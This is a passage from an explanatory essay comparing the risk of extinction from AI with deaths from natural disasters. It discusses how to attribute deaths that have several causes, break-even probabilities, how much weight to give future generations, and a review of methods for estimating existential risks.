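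Kasirzadeh describes how small harms could build up to a catastrophe, but doesn't estimate the probability or how much damage would make society fragile enough to collapse. The account is plausible, but societies also repair damage, for example by passing laws or replacing insecure software. Small harms build up to a catastrophe only if they arrive faster than people can deal with them, and no one has measured both rates.

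### Deaths on both lists

If AI weakened a society and a modest shock then brought it down, that shock might be a storm. Smaller disasters already have several causes. Suppose a flood kills 1,000 people, 400 of whom would have lived if an automated warning system hadn't failed. A record of natural disasters would list 1,000 deaths, and a record of device failures might list 400. Adding the two would give 1,400 deaths because it would count 400 of them twice.

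Suppose 300 of the 1,000 would have survived the weaker flood that would have occurred without climate change. Some of them may be among the 400, since either a weaker flood or a working warning would have saved them. Other people among the 1,000 may have needed both, so they are in neither group. The shares due to different causes therefore don't have to add up to the total.

An analyst can compare the hazards fairly by estimating separately how many deaths would be prevented by removing each cause. In this example, removing the flood would save 1,000 people and repairing the device would save 400. Both numbers are correct, and we can compare them but not add them. Whether to count the 300 as deaths from the natural disaster depends on the question. An insurer that has to pay for the flood will include them, while someone comparing nature with human technology should probably exclude them.

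Some natural hazards are dangerous largely because of what people have built near them. In *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024), Lara Mani and colleagues write about volcanoes close to important factories and transport routes, where even a fairly small eruption could cause harm worldwide. In another chapter, Adrian Currie writes that the distinction between natural and human-caused risk has a limited "shelf-life", because the scale of a natural risk depends partly on how well people have prepared for it.

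### Lives that AI might save

AI could also reduce the harm from natural disasters. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the possibility that safe AI could automate many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes, and McAleese suggests a very capable AI could protect humanity from asteroids and super-eruptions. Neither estimates how many lives this would save.

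The size of the natural risk limits how much AI can help by reducing it. If AI prevented half of the deaths that Munich Re counts, it would save 8,900 people a year. An added 0.011% chance of extinction from AI per century would cancel that benefit. Even if AI removed every natural threat to humanity's long-term prospects, it would lower the existential risk by only about 0.01 percentage points per century on Ord's figures. Protection from natural disasters is therefore a weak reason to accept a 1% risk from AI. Faster medical progress or economic growth might be a better reason, and *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how large a risk of extinction a well-meaning planner would accept in return for growth.

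Reducing deaths from natural disasters would also lower the level of risk at which AI becomes the greater danger. If better warnings cut disaster deaths to 8,900 a year, the break-even probability would fall from 0.022% to 0.011%. If AI helped improve those warnings, Gangu's prediction could come true partly because AI had reduced disaster deaths.

### Future generations

The calculation so far counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Ord and colleagues think this may well be the greatest part of the loss. Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that losing future generations might be especially bad in the case of humans, because human technology has allowed huge increases in population and living standards, and humans are the only species with a realistic prospect of settling beyond the Earth.

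Suppose we expect another 82 billion people to live if humanity survives, and count each of them as much as someone alive today. Extinction is then eleven times as bad as 8.2 billion deaths, and the break-even probability falls from 0.022% to 0.002%. With a trillion future people it would be about 0.0002%. Some philosophers would keep it at 0.022% because they think a person who never exists can't be harmed.

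Giving more weight to future people makes extinction more important, whether AI or nature causes it. Ordinary storms and earthquakes would become a negligible part of the comparison because they have no realistic chance of ending humanity. The ranking would then depend on whether AI or nature is more likely to cause extinction, and the superforecasters considered AI about 100 times as likely. Munich Re's averages would no longer matter, and the comparison would rely even more on forecasts that nobody can check.

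### Which method suits which hazard

Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard and rated the methods behind them. They considered how well each method uses the evidence (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can use it, and how useful its results are. The ratings are informal judgements. The table shows the methods most relevant to AI and natural hazards.

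| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low | Volcanoes, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and others |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High | Asteroids, climate, pandemics |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | AI, nuclear war |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium | None |
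| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | AI, nuclear war, existential risk in general |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi studies | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Pandemics, nuclear war, existential risk in general |

A large-scale model works for asteroids because astronomers understand orbits and can compare the model with telescope counts. Insurers can similarly check their catastrophe models for storms and earthquakes against claims. Extrapolating from ash deposits is a reasonable way to estimate how often super-eruptions happen, but estimating the deaths requires climate models and judgements about how people would cope with failed harvests.

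Extrapolation isn't always objective. Beard, Rowe and Fox found two estimates of the chance that a laboratory accident would start an influenza pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million because of the choice of inputs.

Every AI estimate in the review relied at least partly on opinion. Beard, Rowe and Fox recommended replacing loosely organised surveys on AI with structured elicitation. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study has since done this for harm over five years, though not for extinction. A Bayesian network might add more, but specialists would still have to supply the probabilities. For ordinary device failures, where claims and crash reports exist, counting those is a better start than asking for opinions.

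Beard, Rowe and Fox give more weight to a team's resources and purpose than to the hazard, and think researchers could use most of the methods far more widely. That is true of fault trees and elicitation, which need only informed people, but less true of extrapolation, which can't produce a frequency for something that has never happened.

Baum noticed that the easier methods in the review tend to give poorer results. In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, GCRI's summary of his reply, he adds that estimating a probability is worth the effort mainly when it could change a decision, and that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final number. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease, but argue that researchers could easily improve both. Many of the studies they had reviewed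 gave no range for their estimates and didn't explain the reasoning behind them, though doing so would have taken little extra work.
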